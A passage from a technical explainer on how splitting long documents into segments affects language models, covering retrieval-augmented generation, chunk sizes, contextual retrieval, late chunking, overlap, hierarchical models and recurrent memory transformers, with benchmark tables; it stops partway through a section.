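Even when a fact needs only two sentences, they may be far apart. The first sentence of one DocRED document mentions Espoo Cathedral and Finland, and the sixth mentions the cathedral and a parish. Together they connect the parish to Finland, but a split anywhere between them would separate the evidence. For 71.7% of relations, groups of up to three neighbouring sentences that mention both entities covered all the marked evidence. The other 28% is a rough estimate of how many depend on more distant text. It may be too high,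 because DocRED's annotators marked every relevant sentence, including ones that weren't strictly necessary.

Huang and colleagues then gave a small neural network only the sentences that seemed to connect the two entities, an average of 2.7 of the eight. Its F1 was 56.23, compared with 51.06 for the same type of network given the whole document. The gain was similar for relations within one sentence and across several. Leaving out irrelevant text can help even when a document is short.

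The selection rules searched the whole document for both entities and could put the first and sixth sentences together. A program that splits the document at fixed points and reads one segment at a time can't do that. The network was also an older type than the transformer, so the gain may be a different size in current models.

Huang and colleagues also cite earlier research showing that most relations across sentences arise from coreference, meaning that one sentence states the whole fact but refers to an entity as "it" or "the company". Replacing these references with full names before splitting the document should therefore preserve many of these relations.

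### Filling in a database record

Businesses often need several values from one document, such as the parties, date and governing law of a contract. Townsend and colleagues developed a model that encodes a document's segments separately but combines them when it writes a record of these values. They compared it with conventional systems that label the relevant words and then apply hand-written rules.

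| Documents | Combined segments, F1 | Labels and rules, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Political advertising forms (DeepForm) | 0.900 | 0.761 |
| Confidentiality agreements (Kleister-NDA) | 0.809 | 0.777 |
| Charity reports (Kleister-Charity) | 0.561 | 0.801 |

Combining the segments worked better on two collections and much worse on the third. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of splitting, because the conventional systems also had rules written for each type of value. Their strong result on charity reports shows that values can be extracted without combining the whole document inside one model. If each value appears in a single place, software can label it there and then choose between the candidates.

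### The same model with a whole document and with segments

The clearest comparison comes from Xu and colleagues, who gave the same model the same 128,000-token inputs both whole and split into segments. In the split version, the model processed each segment separately and then combined its own results. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, except for open questions, where it gives F1.

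| Task | Model | Whole text | 1,000-token segments | 16,000-token segments | 64,000-token segments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a value | GPT-4o mini | 60 | 99 | 100 | 98 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 99 | 100 | 91 |
| Find a number by rank | GPT-4o mini | 11 | 49 | 50 | 45 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 9 | 47 | 57 | 39 |
| Open questions | GPT-4o mini | 23 | 22 | 37 | 39 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 56 | 44 | 63 | 41 |
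| Multiple-choice questions | GPT-4o mini | 31 | 33 | 44 | 38 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 15 | 26 | 31 |
| Name a masked character | GPT-4o mini | 19 | 12 | 15 | 16 |
| | Llama 3.1 70B | 18 | 4 | 7 | 17 |

Splitting the text into segments worked much better when the model had to look up one value or find, say, the third-largest number in a list. For both tasks, each segment can supply everything needed from its part of the text.

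On open questions about long texts, Llama scored 12 points lower with 1,000-token segments than with the whole text, but 7 points higher with 16,000-token segments. Very short segments separate related passages, but the model has more trouble finding relevant passages in very long inputs.

Naming a masked character in a script was the only task in the table on which both models did best with the whole text. Llama's accuracy rose steadily with segment length, from 4% at 1,000 tokens to 17% at 64,000, which was almost the same as its accuracy with the whole script. All the inputs were equally long, so length alone can't explain why splitting hurt this task and helped with the others. Overlapping neighbouring segments by 1,000 tokens didn't change Llama's accuracy on this task, as expected when the clues are spread throughout the script.

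The benefit of splitting also depends on how well a model handles long inputs. GPT-4o, a larger model than GPT-4o mini, looked up values perfectly in the whole text, so splitting could not improve its accuracy on that task. But it found only 33% of the ranked numbers, while GPT-4o mini found 50% with 16,000-token segments.

Xu and colleagues explain this mathematically by defining a system's loss as −log ρ, where ρ is the share of a perfect score it keeps. Llama's accuracy at looking up values was 91% at 64,000 tokens and 15% at 128,000. With natural logarithms, the losses are 0.09 and 1.90, so doubling the text multiplied the loss by about 20. If each fixed-length segment adds at most a constant loss, doubling the text only doubles the upper limit on the total loss from splitting. As long as the loss from processing the whole text keeps growing faster than the text's length, it must eventually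 exceed the loss from splitting.

That conclusion depends on the loss from broken connections growing no faster than the length of the text. It also doesn't establish the length at which the crossover occurs. For naming characters, the crossover had not occurred by 128,000 tokens.

These models date from 2024, and newer ones may lose less accuracy on long inputs, which would reduce the advantage of splitting. The test also favoured splitting because another language model rewrote the instructions to suit each segmented task. With simpler instructions, the segmented versions did worse on number-finding and multiple-choice questions.

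A developer can find a suitable segment length by testing a few documents. For open questions, Xu and colleagues tried each candidate length on five randomly chosen documents and used the one with the highest average score. For all three models they tested, this gave the same final score as trying every length on every document.

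## How does splitting affect search and answers built on retrieved passages?

Many products select the few segments that seem most relevant to a question and give only those to a generative model. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), can answer questions about collections far larger than any context window. It also adds a way to lose evidence, because the model can't use a segment that is intact in the database but wasn't selected.

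### How it works

The software prepares the documents before anyone asks a question:

1. It splits each document into segments, usually of a few hundred tokens.
2. An embedding model turns each segment into a vector.
3. A database stores each vector with the segment's text.

When a user asks a question, three more steps follow:

4. The same embedding model turns the question into a vector.
5. The database finds the segments whose vectors are nearest to it, typically between 5 and 40 of them.
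6. The software puts these segments and the question into a prompt, and a generative model writes the answer.

"Nearest" usually means the highest cosine similarity. For a question vector q and a segment vector s, this is:

cos(q, s) = (q · s) / (|q| |s|)

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

Many systems add keyword search, because embeddings can miss exact strings such as error codes. Some also add a reranker, a slower model that processes the question together with each candidate segment to rank the candidates by relevance.

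### How a search misses the right passage

Anthropic's *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* gives the example of a user who asks how much ACME Corp's revenue grew in the second quarter of 2023. The relevant segment of ACME's report gives the company's revenue growth as 3% over the previous quarter, but doesn't include the company's name or the quarter. If the name and quarter appear only on the cover page, splitting puts them in a different segment.

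The 3% segment would have the same vector if it came from any other company's report. Suppose the database also contains last year's report, with the sentence "ACME Corp's revenue grew by 8% in the second quarter of 2022". This sentence matches the question's company, subject and quarter, so the search may rank it higher, and the model may answer 8%. The model could still detect this error from the year in the sentence. But if the search returns another company's growth figure from a segment that doesn't name the company, the model can't detect the mistake from the text.

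*Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) tested this effect on texts about football. The researchers started with paragraphs that made sense on their own and gradually removed details that appeared elsewhere in the same document. Ordinary embedding search became much less accurate.

### Short segments and long segments

A longer segment is more likely to include the company's name. But many models compute a segment's embedding by averaging its token vectors. A 50-token statement makes up half of that average in a 100-token segment and only 5% in a 1,000-token segment, where the rest may be about other subjects.

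Bhat, Rudat and colleagues measured this trade-off with two embedding models, Stella and Snowflake, in *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval* (2025). The table shows the percentage of questions for which the top-ranked segment contained the answer.

| Collection | Average answer in tokens | Stella: 64 tokens | Stella: 512 | Stella: 1,024 | Snowflake: 64 tokens | Snowflake: 512 | Snowflake: 1,024 |
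|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD (encyclopedia) | 3.9 | 64.2 | 49.8 | 38.6 | 60.9 | 46.2 | 42.9 |
| NewsQA (news) | 5.2 | 37.8 | 56.0 | 52.0 | 32.0 | 57.3 | 66.7 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 6.8 | 17.2 | 38.5 | 34.9 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 47.7 |
| COVID-QA (medicine) | 11.1 | 52.1 | 40.6 | 30.8 | 39.0 | 43.2 | 54.2 |
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 12.6 | 4.2 | 8.9 | 10.7 | 3.4 | 8.9 | 10.4 |
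| TechQA (technical support) | 46.9 | 4.9 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 4.5 | 58.1 | 71.5 |

No single segment length was best. On the medical texts, Stella did best with 64 tokens and Snowflake with 1,024. Across the six collections Bhat and colleagues tested, Stella was ahead on all six at 64 tokens, and Snowflake was ahead on five at 1,024. These results suggest the opposite of their conclusion that Stella benefits more from long segments and Snowflake from short ones.

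The test favoured long segments in two ways. A 1,024-token segment contains 16 times as much text as a 64-token one, so it is more likely to include the answer by chance. Short segments are also more likely to split an answer. By the boundary formula given earlier, a 47-token answer has about a 72% chance of being split across 64-token segments. The researchers looked for the exact answer in the text, so many split answers in TechQA probably counted as failures even when the search had found the right place.

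A fairer comparison gives the generative model the same amount of text each time. In *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, Bennani and Moslonka (2026) filled a fixed token budget with the highest-ranked segments, whatever their length. They recommend segments of 150 to 300 tokens. Their search used weighted words instead of ordinary embeddings, so this range may not suit every system.

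A single vector for a whole document works less well when the document is very long. In *Lost in a Single Vector* (2026), a single vector did as well as splitting for texts of 4,000 tokens. At 32,000 tokens its score fell to 0.08, while versions split into segments of 512 or 1,024 tokens stayed above 0.64.

### Where to cut, and whether to overlap

Semantic splitting tries to keep each subject in its own segment. The software embeds every sentence, compares neighbouring sentences, and starts a new segment where the similarity drops. This takes many more runs of the embedding model than cutting at fixed lengths.

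Complex splitting methods rarely improve results enough to justify the extra work. Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?*, compared eight methods using three embedding models. In a collection of a million web pages, the top 100 results included between 4 and 9 percentage points fewer of the relevant documents with semantic splitting than with fixed 512-token segments. *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also found fixed lengths competitive with more complex methods, and much faster. Bennani and Moslonka got equally good answers from semantic splitting and from ending segments between sentences, as long as the model received no more than about 5,000 tokens. Both methods did better than cutting at a fixed token count.

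The survey *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) reports that semantic splitting has helped mainly on artificial documents made by joining unrelated texts. Ordinary prose tends to change subject gradually, which leaves no obvious place to cut. The method may still suit meeting notes or news digests, where the subject changes abruptly.

The choice of where to split a document can affect maintenance more than accuracy. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (Bian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared three splitting methods on successive versions of 116 Wikipedia articles. With 2,048 tokens of retrieved text, the methods' average success at finding the evidence differed by less than two points within each language. But when segments have a fixed length, inserting a word moves every later boundary. After one edit that changed 0.13% of an article, the software had to recompute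 embeddings for 49% of the text with fixed-length segments and 8% when it split at paragraphs first.

The results for overlap are mixed. Bennani and Moslonka found no measurable benefit from a 20% overlap, which makes an index 25% larger (1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25). In Bian and colleagues' English articles, overlaps of 32 and 64 tokens lowered the success rate by 3.0 and 3.9 points, probably because repeated text used up the token budget. The smaller drop could be due to chance. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that, with 256-token segments, a 32-token overlap raised the success rate on Indian government regulations from about 0.87 to 0.90, and a 64-token overlap did less well. A small overlap may help when a boundary would otherwise cut through a rule, but all of these overlaps are too short to carry a company's name from the cover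 page to page 40.

### Late chunking

In ordinary splitting, the software cuts the text and then embeds each segment. Late chunking reverses this order:

1. The embedding model processes the whole document at once and produces a vector for every token.
2. The software divides these token vectors into segments.
3. It averages the vectors in each segment.

If hₜ is the vector of token t and segment c contains |c| tokens, the segment's embedding is:

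v(c) = (1/|c|) Σ hₜ, summed over the tokens t in c

In the ACME report, self-attention can now add information from "ACME Corp" on the cover page to the vector for "the company" before the software splits the document. The database still stores one vector per segment, and the method needs no additional model.

It needs an embedding model with a long window. *Chunking Strategies for Multimodal AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of Jina-embeddings-v2, which can process 8,192 tokens. The software must also hold all the token vectors in memory until it averages them, and Caspari and colleagues measured high memory use during indexing.

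A 100,000-token report would not fit in an 8,192-token window, so the software would have to divide it into at least 13 parts and apply late chunking to each. A segment in the tenth part would then get no information from the cover page. Context fragmentation would still occur, but at fewer boundaries. If the developer passes in the whole report, the embedding software may silently drop everything after the first 8,192 tokens.

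### Contextual retrieval

Anthropic's method, published in 2024, adds the missing context as text. A language model receives the whole document and one of its segments, and writes a description of 50 to 100 tokens explaining how the segment fits into the document. For the 3% segment, the description says that it comes from a financial filing on ACME Corp's performance in the second quarter of 2023. The software puts the description in front of the segment, then computes an embedding of the combined text and adds that text to the keyword index.

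Anthropic tested the method on code, fiction and scientific papers, and measured how often the relevant material was missing from the top 20 segments:

| Method | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 5.7% |
| Embeddings with descriptions | 3.7% |
| The same, plus keyword search with descriptions | 2.9% |
| The same, plus a reranker | 1.9% |

Anthropic advertises the overall change as a 67% reduction in failures. The descriptions alone cut the failure rate from 5.7% to 3.7%, a 35% reduction. The rest of the reduction comes from adding keyword search and a reranker, which also help without descriptions. Anthropic sells the models that write the descriptions, and its test data are not public.

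The company put the cost at $1.02 per million document tokens, assuming 8,000-token documents and 800-token segments. The price per token rises with document length because the model must process the whole document for each segment. An 8,000-token document has ten segments, so the model processes 80,000 tokens of document text. An 80,000-token document has 100 segments and requires 8 million tokens, so ten times the text costs about 100 times as much. Caching the document makes each repeat cheaper but does not change this pattern.

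The method also depends on the context window of the model that writes the descriptions. If a document exceeds that window, the software can supply only the text around each segment, and the description may again lack the company's name.

### Embedding models trained to use the surrounding document

Late chunking works with existing embedding models, but most of them were not trained to pick out information from elsewhere in a document that is useful for search. *Context is Gold* describes a way to train them to do this. During training, the model processes several long documents, each as a whole, and learns to place a question's vector closer to the right segment's vector and further from those of the wrong segments.

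The wrong segments come from two places. Segments from other documents teach the model to include information that identifies the document, such as the company's name. Segments from the same document teach it to keep neighbouring passages distinct, since otherwise every segment of the ACME report could end up with nearly the same vector. The training minimises a weighted sum of the two errors:

L = λ L(same document) + (1 − λ) L(other documents)

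The researchers set λ to 0.1. Each pass through the training data took less than an hour on one data-centre processor, and the finished model is as fast as ordinary late chunking.

### The ConTEB benchmark

*Context is Gold* also introduced ConTEB, a benchmark of eight search tasks in which the rest of the document should help. Five use practical material such as medical articles, stories and corporate sustainability reports. The researchers designed the other three so that context is essential. In two, on football and geography, a language model removed the subject's name from every segment except the first. The third has 120 questions about one insurance document, whose tables look alike and are often in different segments from their country headings.

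The scores run from 0 to 100 and are higher when the right segment is nearer the top of the first ten results. Averaging the practical and controlled tasks separately shows where the improvements came from:

| Method | Five practical tasks | Three controlled tasks | All eight | Indexing time per document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings | 65.6 | 29.2 | 52.0 | 18 ms |
| Late chunking | 60.6 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 16 ms |
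| Anthropic's method | 67.1 | 81.1 | 72.4 | 1,891 ms |
| Model trained to use context | 70.0 | 84.9 | 75.6 | 15 ms |

Nearly all the gain came from the controlled tasks. On practical material, Anthropic's method scored only 1.5 points higher than ordinary embeddings and took over 100 times as long. These tests used a small open-weight model to write the descriptions, and a stronger model might have produced better results.

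Late chunking lowered the average on practical tasks, mainly because it scored 40.0 on medical articles, where ordinary embeddings scored 61.7. The medical questions often shared technical terms with the right segment, so adding information from the rest of the article only weakened the match. Training raised the late chunking score to 56.0. The trained model was also slightly worse on passages that need no context, scoring 60.4 instead of 63.2.

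The researchers, from two companies and two universities, developed the trained model themselves. To check whether its advantage came just from the additional training data, they trained an ordinary embedding model on the same data. It scored 50.1, slightly less than before.

### Newer comparisons

Companies including Voyage AI and the AI search company Perplexity have since released embedding models that take in the surrounding document. *ConTra* (Hou and Chen, 2026) compared these models with Anthropic's method and with a new method that trains a small language model to write very short descriptions. It tested them on ConTEB and on five collections with a more ordinary mix of questions: web searches, technical support, fairy tales, meetings and company filings. The table averages the results for the five collections.

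| Method | ConTEB: embeddings only | ConTEB: with reranker | Five collections: embeddings only | Five collections: with reranker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embeddings (Qwen3) | 54.8 | 64.8 | 52.1 | 58.7 |
| Voyage AI's contextual model | 79.8 | 73.0 | 62.0 | 63.3 |
| Perplexity's contextual model | 82.1 | 73.1 | 59.8 | 63.0 |
| Anthropic's method | 73.8 | 82.8 | 55.7 | 64.4 |
| Hou and Chen's method | 74.7 | 85.3 | 55.5 | 64.6 |

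On ConTEB, the reranker made results from the contextual embedding models less accurate. These models store the context only in the vector, while the reranker works from the segment's text. The text of the 3% segment doesn't show that it is about ACME, so the reranker could move it down the list. Written descriptions are available to both the reranker and the generative model that writes the answer.

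The improvements were much smaller on the five collections, about four to six points with a reranker. Scores rose most on company filings, from 33.9 to 52.5 with Hou and Chen's method and to 49.4 with Anthropic's. Financial tables often rely on a heading in another segment to identify the company and year, much as in the ACME example.

Hou and Chen have an interest in the success of their own method. They also scored the ConTEB team's trained model at 52.4, compared with 75.6 in that team's own test, so figures from the two studies are not directly comparable.

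Written descriptions can introduce errors. When the researchers checked 200 descriptions by hand, 4.5% contained a factual mistake, even though they had trained the model to avoid unsupported statements. Without that part of the training, 16% did. Long descriptions can also do harm by repeating the same background in front of every segment. When training no longer discouraged length, the average length of one model's descriptions grew from 18 to 239 tokens, and its ConTEB score fell from 84.7 to 70.8.

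Caspari and colleagues found little benefit from either method. In a test on a million Wikipedia articles, adding descriptions changed the share of relevant documents found by less than half a point in either direction, and late chunking lowered it by 0.7 to 5.2 points. However, they counted any segment from the right document as correct. The opening segment usually names the subject, so the test did not measure whether context helps find the right passage within a document.

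They also measured how long the descriptions take to write. The software processed between 0.26 and 5.26 documents per second, depending on the language model's speed, so a million documents would take between 2 and 45 days. Putting the document's title in front of every segment takes almost no time and performed well in most of their tests. If the title includes the company and the quarter, this would fix the ACME search, so it makes sense to try it before generating descriptions.

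### Questions that need every passage

None of these repairs fully works for questions about a whole document or collection. If an answer depends on m segments and the search returns only k of them, the model receives at most k/m of the segments it needs. For example, if 60 incidents are described in separate segments and the search returns 20 segments, the model can count at most a third of the incidents. Retrieving more segments helps, but the number needed isn't known in advance.

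*Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* (Koshorek, Granot and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that asked for the average number of goals per football World Cup, using the Wikipedia pages of all 22 tournaments from 1930 to 2022. The search returned 40 segments of 500 tokens, about 5% of the text, and these gave the total goals for only 13 tournaments. OpenAI's o3 model added up 1,739 goals, divided by 13 and answered 133.8, but the correct average was 123.64. The arithmetic was right, and a user who saw only the final figure would have had no reason to doubt it.

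Across all the World Cup questions, o3 answered 67.6% correctly with retrieved segments and 71.2% with no documents, because it already knew much of the material. On questions about invented hotels, which it could not have known about, it scored 33.1% with retrieval and 4.9% without.

Koshorek and colleagues at AI21 Labs instead propose using a language model to extract the same kinds of facts from every document into a database table, then calculating the answer with a database query. This scored 89.9% on the hotel questions when the researchers chose columns that covered everything the questions asked about, but only 51.8% when a model chose them. On financial reports, a table with automatically chosen columns scored 23.4%, compared with 59.8% for ordinary retrieval. In one case, the table recorded both a million and a billion as 1.

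Other tests suggest that the problem is widespread:

- Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregation Queries over Unstructured Text*, asked questions such as how many datasets a set of research papers used for a certain purpose. Basic RAG retrieved 4.2% of the relevant segments, and 0.8% after the researchers added unrelated documents. Their own system searched repeatedly and found 21.1% in the larger collection, but its counts were further from the truth on average, so finding more evidence did not guarantee a better answer.
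- Luo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation*, asked for counts, rankings and extreme values across more than 2,000 résumés. The best existing method scored 1.51 out of 100 and their own scored 6.63.

These tests used collections of documents, but the same limit applies to a single long document once software has split it.

"Is there any" questions pose a further problem because one passage can show that a contract contains a penalty clause, but only the whole contract can show that it doesn't. If the search misses the clause, the model can wrongly say there isn't one, just as it can when the clause is lost to truncation. Bennani and Moslonka asked their model questions that people had been able to answer from Wikipedia, and told it to answer "NONE" if the retrieved text was insufficient. It answered "NONE" to about 30% of them when it received 500 tokens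 of text and about 11% when it received 10,000.

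## Can overlap, hierarchical models or memory reconnect the segments?

Each method carries some information across segment boundaries, but none restores everything that splitting removes. The table compares the main methods.

| Method | What crosses a boundary | How far it reaches | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | The text in the shared part | Less than one window | Repeated processing |
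| Hierarchical model | One vector per segment | Whole document | Loses detail within segments |
| Selection | The token vectors with the highest expected value | Whole document | Loses everything not selected |
| Stored states | The vectors of recent tokens in every layer | About one segment per layer, forwards only | Takes up a lot of memory |
| Memory vectors | A small, fixed number of vectors | No set limit, forwards only | New information displaces old |

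### Overlap

Suppose that overlapping windows of L tokens start every S tokens. A window contains two words d tokens apart only if it starts at one of L − d positions, and every S-th position is the start of a window. The chance that at least one window contains both words is therefore:

min(1, (L − d)/S)

If d is L or more, no window can contain both. The table applies the formula to windows of 512 tokens.

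| Distance in tokens | No overlap (S = 512) | Half overlap (S = 256) | Three-quarters overlap (S = 128) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 256 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 384 | 25% | 50% | 100% |
| 448 | 12.5% | 25% | 50% |
| 512 or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Processing | 1× | 2× | 4× |

When windows of L tokens start every S tokens, two words always share a window if they are no further apart than the overlap, L − S. Overlap increases the amount of processing by a factor of about L/S. With 512-token windows, a 4,096-token document needs 8 windows without overlap and 15 with half overlap. Guaranteeing a shared window for words 448 tokens apart would require starting a window every 64 tokens, which takes about eight times the processing.

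In the supply contract described earlier, overlapping the segments by half would reconnect the pronoun at the start of segment 4 with the Supplier in the previous sentence, but not the payment rule in segment 2 with its exception in segment 7, which is more than 2,000 tokens away. This limit may be why overlap added less than a point on hospital records and did not help BERT with coreference.

Overlapping windows can work less well than processing a document whole, even when the document exceeds the model's training length. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* tested both methods on sustainability reports that were too long for an embedding model trained on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. Late chunking in overlapping windows of 8,192 tokens scored 25.4, while processing each report whole scored 43.1, which surprised the researchers. One possible reason is that every segment could then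 draw on the report's opening pages. The result comes from a single collection, and BERT can't process documents beyond its training length this way because its table of positions is fixed.

### Merging the results of overlapping windows

Each token in the shared part gets two predictions, which may conflict. A common rule, used in Google's original code for question answering with BERT, is to keep the prediction from the window that gives the token more context on its shorter side. With half overlap, token 500 has only 12 tokens after it in the first window, but 243 before it and 268 after it in the second, so the software keeps the second window's prediction. This rule gives every token except those near the ends of the document at least 128 tokens of context on both sides.

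Software can also average the probabilities from overlapping windows. Suppose "Jordan" refers to a country, and the window with good context gives this label 80%. If the other window gives "person" 70%, the average is still higher for "country", at 55% to 45%. If the other window gives "person" 90%, the average is higher for the wrong label, at 55% to 45%. Averaging works best when predictions near the edge of a window are uncertain rather than confidently wrong.

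A program that extracts or counts items from overlapping segments must also remove duplicates, because it finds everything in the overlap twice. It should compare the items' positions in the document instead of their wording. Otherwise, it might treat two separate payments of 500 euros as one.

### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model can connect segments at any distance. An encoder model turns each segment sᵢ into a vector zᵢ, and a second transformer applies self-attention to these vectors:

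zᵢ = Encoder(sᵢ)

output = Transformer(z₁, …, zₗ)

Khan and T describe an early hierarchical model by Pappagari and colleagues, who ran BERT on each segment and combined the outputs with a recurrent or transformer layer.

The second transformer adds little computation. For a 4,096-token document split into eight segments, it compares 64 pairs of segments, while the encoder compares about two million pairs of tokens.

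However, the second transformer receives only the segment vectors. If segment 7 of the contract gets the same vector whether payment for chilled goods is due in 10 days or 14, the output will also be the same. A larger second transformer can't solve this, because its input doesn't distinguish the two deadlines.

Developers can train both levels together, so the encoder learns to keep the details that usually matter for the task. But it processes each segment separately, so which details it keeps can't depend on the other segments. If segment 1 defines 20 terms, its vector (768 numbers in the smaller BERT) must preserve all 20 definitions in case a later segment uses one.

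The method therefore suits tasks where each segment can contribute a simple signal. When the task is to assign diagnosis codes, for example, a segment's vector may only need to show that the text mentions heart failure. This is consistent with the hierarchical model's good results on hospital records.

Hierarchical models have done worse than truncation on other collections. *ChuLo* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2024) compared BERT on the first 512 tokens with ToBERT, the transformer version of Pappagari's model, which processes the whole document. The table shows accuracy for the two news collections and F1 for the EU laws, and includes the paper's own method.

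| Collection | BERT, first 512 tokens | ToBERT | ChuLo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politically extreme news | 92.0 | 89.5 | 95.4 |
| Unreliable news sources | 58.0 | 37.0 | 64.4 |
| EU laws | 73.1 | 67.6 | 73.3 |
| EU laws, sections reordered | 70.5 | 67.3 | 72.4 |

In Park and colleagues' test with reordered laws, described earlier, ToBERT lost only 0.3 points. It was much less sensitive than BERT to the position of the evidence, but still scored lower. These documents average only about 700 to 1,150 tokens, so BERT missed less text than it would in a hospital record. ToBERT's poor results may also reflect how it was trained.

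### Giving key phrases more weight

ChuLo also reduces each segment to one vector, but tries to preserve its most important words:

1. The software divides the document into short segments.
2. A language model helps to rank phrases from the whole document, and the software keeps the top 15.
3. The software averages the token vectors in each segment, giving tokens from these key phrases more weight.
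4. BERT processes up to 512 segment vectors as if they were tokens.

If eₜ is the vector of token t and wₜ its weight, the segment's vector is:

c = Σ wₜeₜ / Σ wₜ

Suppose a ten-token segment contains two key tokens with a weight of 4 and eight others with a weight of 1. The key tokens then make up half of the average, instead of a fifth with equal weights. With segments this short, BERT could cover 5,120 tokens.

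ChuLo beat ToBERT on all four collections, and it beat BERT reading only the first 512 tokens by 0.2 to 6.4 points. Small differences mean little here, because Li and colleagues also report a different score, 67.4, for ChuLo on the same unreliable news articles. Of the 49 articles in that collection with more than 2,048 tokens, ChuLo classified four more correctly than GPT-4o, which had no training on the task (79.6% compared with 71.4%).

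ChuLo also labelled named entities in the 20 longest documents of a standard collection, scoring 93.3 to Longformer's 55.6. Longformer's 4,096-token limit probably explains part of the gap, because the longest documents had nearly 10,000 tokens. On another collection, in which every document fitted within the limit, ChuLo led by only 1.3 points.

The method depends on the quality of the phrase extraction, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an exception that appears once in a contract may contain none of the top 15 phrases, and would then get little weight even if the answer depends on it.

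### Selecting token vectors

A model can instead keep separate vectors for the most useful tokens. Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chunk, Align, Select*, did this with BART, a transformer that has an encoder for the input and a decoder that writes the output:

1. **Chunk.** The software divides the document into segments, keeping sentences whole, and adds a marker at the start and end of each.
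2. **Align.** After every encoder layer, the software averages the start markers' vectors across all segments and gives every segment this average. It does the same with the end markers.
3. **Select.** A small network goes through the encoded tokens and chooses which to pass to the decoder.

Alignment lets segments exchange information during encoding, but only through two averaged vectors. In a document with 100 segments, each segment contributes 1% of each average, so a single date or exception is unlikely to be preserved.

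The selection network learns by trial and error. It receives a higher reward when the decoder assigns a high probability to the correct output, and the reward for choosing a token is larger if the decoder gives that token more attention. A separate reward for skipping tokens limits the number chosen, which settled at around 2,048.

Xie and colleagues removed each step in turn. Without the first step, the model could process only 1,024 tokens and alignment no longer worked. The score for NarrativeQA, which has questions about books and film scripts, is F1. The other scores are based on ROUGE, which measures how many words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person.

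| Collection | Full method | No alignment | No selection | 1,024-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers (arXiv) | 36.5 | 36.1 | 32.7 | 30.1 |
| US government reports | 37.5 | 37.1 | 32.9 | 31.2 |
| TV transcripts (SummScreen) | 25.2 | 20.7 | 19.6 | 19.7 |
| Books and scripts (NarrativeQA) | 31.8 | 31.5 | 23.2 | 21.7 |

Selection added between 3.4 and 8.6 points on all seven collections in the study. Alignment changed the score by less than 0.6 points on six of them, about as much as scores varied between runs, but added 4.5 points on SummScreen. The plot of a TV episode emerges from dialogue scattered throughout the transcript, so giving each segment information about the whole may help more there.

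For most of these collections, then, passing the decoder fewer, better-chosen vectors mattered more than connecting the segments during encoding. The selected vectors still come from segments that the encoder processed almost separately, so selecting the vector for a word like "it" will not supply a referent that is missing from its segment.

### Transformer-XL: reusing stored states

Another approach is to process segments in order and keep information from earlier ones. Transformer-XL stores the vectors that each layer produced for the previous segment. When it processes the next segment, the new tokens can draw on these stored vectors as well as on one another.

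Let Hτ be the vectors for segment τ from the layer below, and Hτ₊₁ those for the next segment. The model joins the two sets:

H̃ = [SG(Hτ) ∘ Hτ₊₁]

Q = Hτ₊₁W_Q, K = H̃W_K, V = H̃W_V

The symbol ∘ means placing one set after the other. The queries come only from the new segment's tokens, but the keys and values come from both segments. SG stands for "stop gradient", so training on the new segment does not adjust the earlier segment's calculations. This saves computation, but the model never directly learns to store what later segments will need.

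Information can travel further than one segment. The stored vectors for segment 3 already contain information from segment 2, which a lower layer passed on. Each additional layer extends the reach by about one segment, so a model with N layers and segments of L tokens can reach back at most about N × L tokens. With 12 layers and 512-token segments, that is 6,144 tokens. More distant information passes through more layers and may be weaker as a result.

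The stored vectors also need a different way to encode positions. If numbering restarted at 1 in every segment, the model could not distinguish the fifth token of the old segment from the fifth token of the new one. Transformer-XL therefore encodes the distance between tokens.

In *Transformer-XL*, removing the stored states raised perplexity (lower is better) from 26.8 to 29.0 on Wikipedia articles. It also raised perplexity from 25.2 to 27.1 on a collection of shuffled sentences, where distant text doesn't help. The second result suggests that much of the benefit comes from restoring the missing start of sentences cut at a boundary, rather than from connecting distant passages.

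The researchers also measured usable context, the length beyond which more text brings little further improvement. They tested two groups of models and focused on the hardest 10% of predictions.

| Model | Usable context in words |
|---|---|
| **Larger models** | |
| Transformer-XL | 900 |
| Best older recurrent network | 500 |
| **Smaller models** | |
| Transformer-XL | 700 |
| Transformer-XL without stored states | 300 |
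| Ordinary transformer | 128 |

The paper reports gains of 80% over recurrent networks (900 versus 500) and about 450% over ordinary transformers (700 versus 128), with the two comparisons drawn from different groups. Even 900 is only two or three pages of text, much less than the theoretical reach.

Reusing stored states is far faster than extreme overlap. In a speed test, an ordinary transformer moved its window forward by one token for every prediction and recomputed everything each time. With a context of 3,800 tokens, it took 1,874 times as long as Transformer-XL, which reuses stored states.

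Information travels only forwards, so an exception in segment 7 can't change the vectors the model has already computed for segment 2. The model can still combine the exception with the payment rule in its answer, but only if it retains enough of the rule until segment 7.

### Recurrent Memory Transformer: a few memory vectors

Transformer-XL needs a lot of memory because it stores a vector for every recent token in every layer. Bulatov, Kuratov and Burtsev (2022), in *Recurrent Memory Transformer*, replaced these with a few memory vectors:

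1. The software places the same m memory vectors before and after the segment's tokens.
2. The transformer processes everything together. The tokens can draw on the memory at the start, while the memory at the end collects information from the segment.
3. The updated vectors from the end become the memory for the next segment.

Unlike in Transformer-XL, training can adjust how the model writes to memory based on its errors in later segments. This improved the results considerably but used more computer memory and sometimes made training unstable.

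The table compares models with 16 layers on Wikipedia text, in segments of 50 tokens. Transformer-XL stores 16 vectors for each earlier token.

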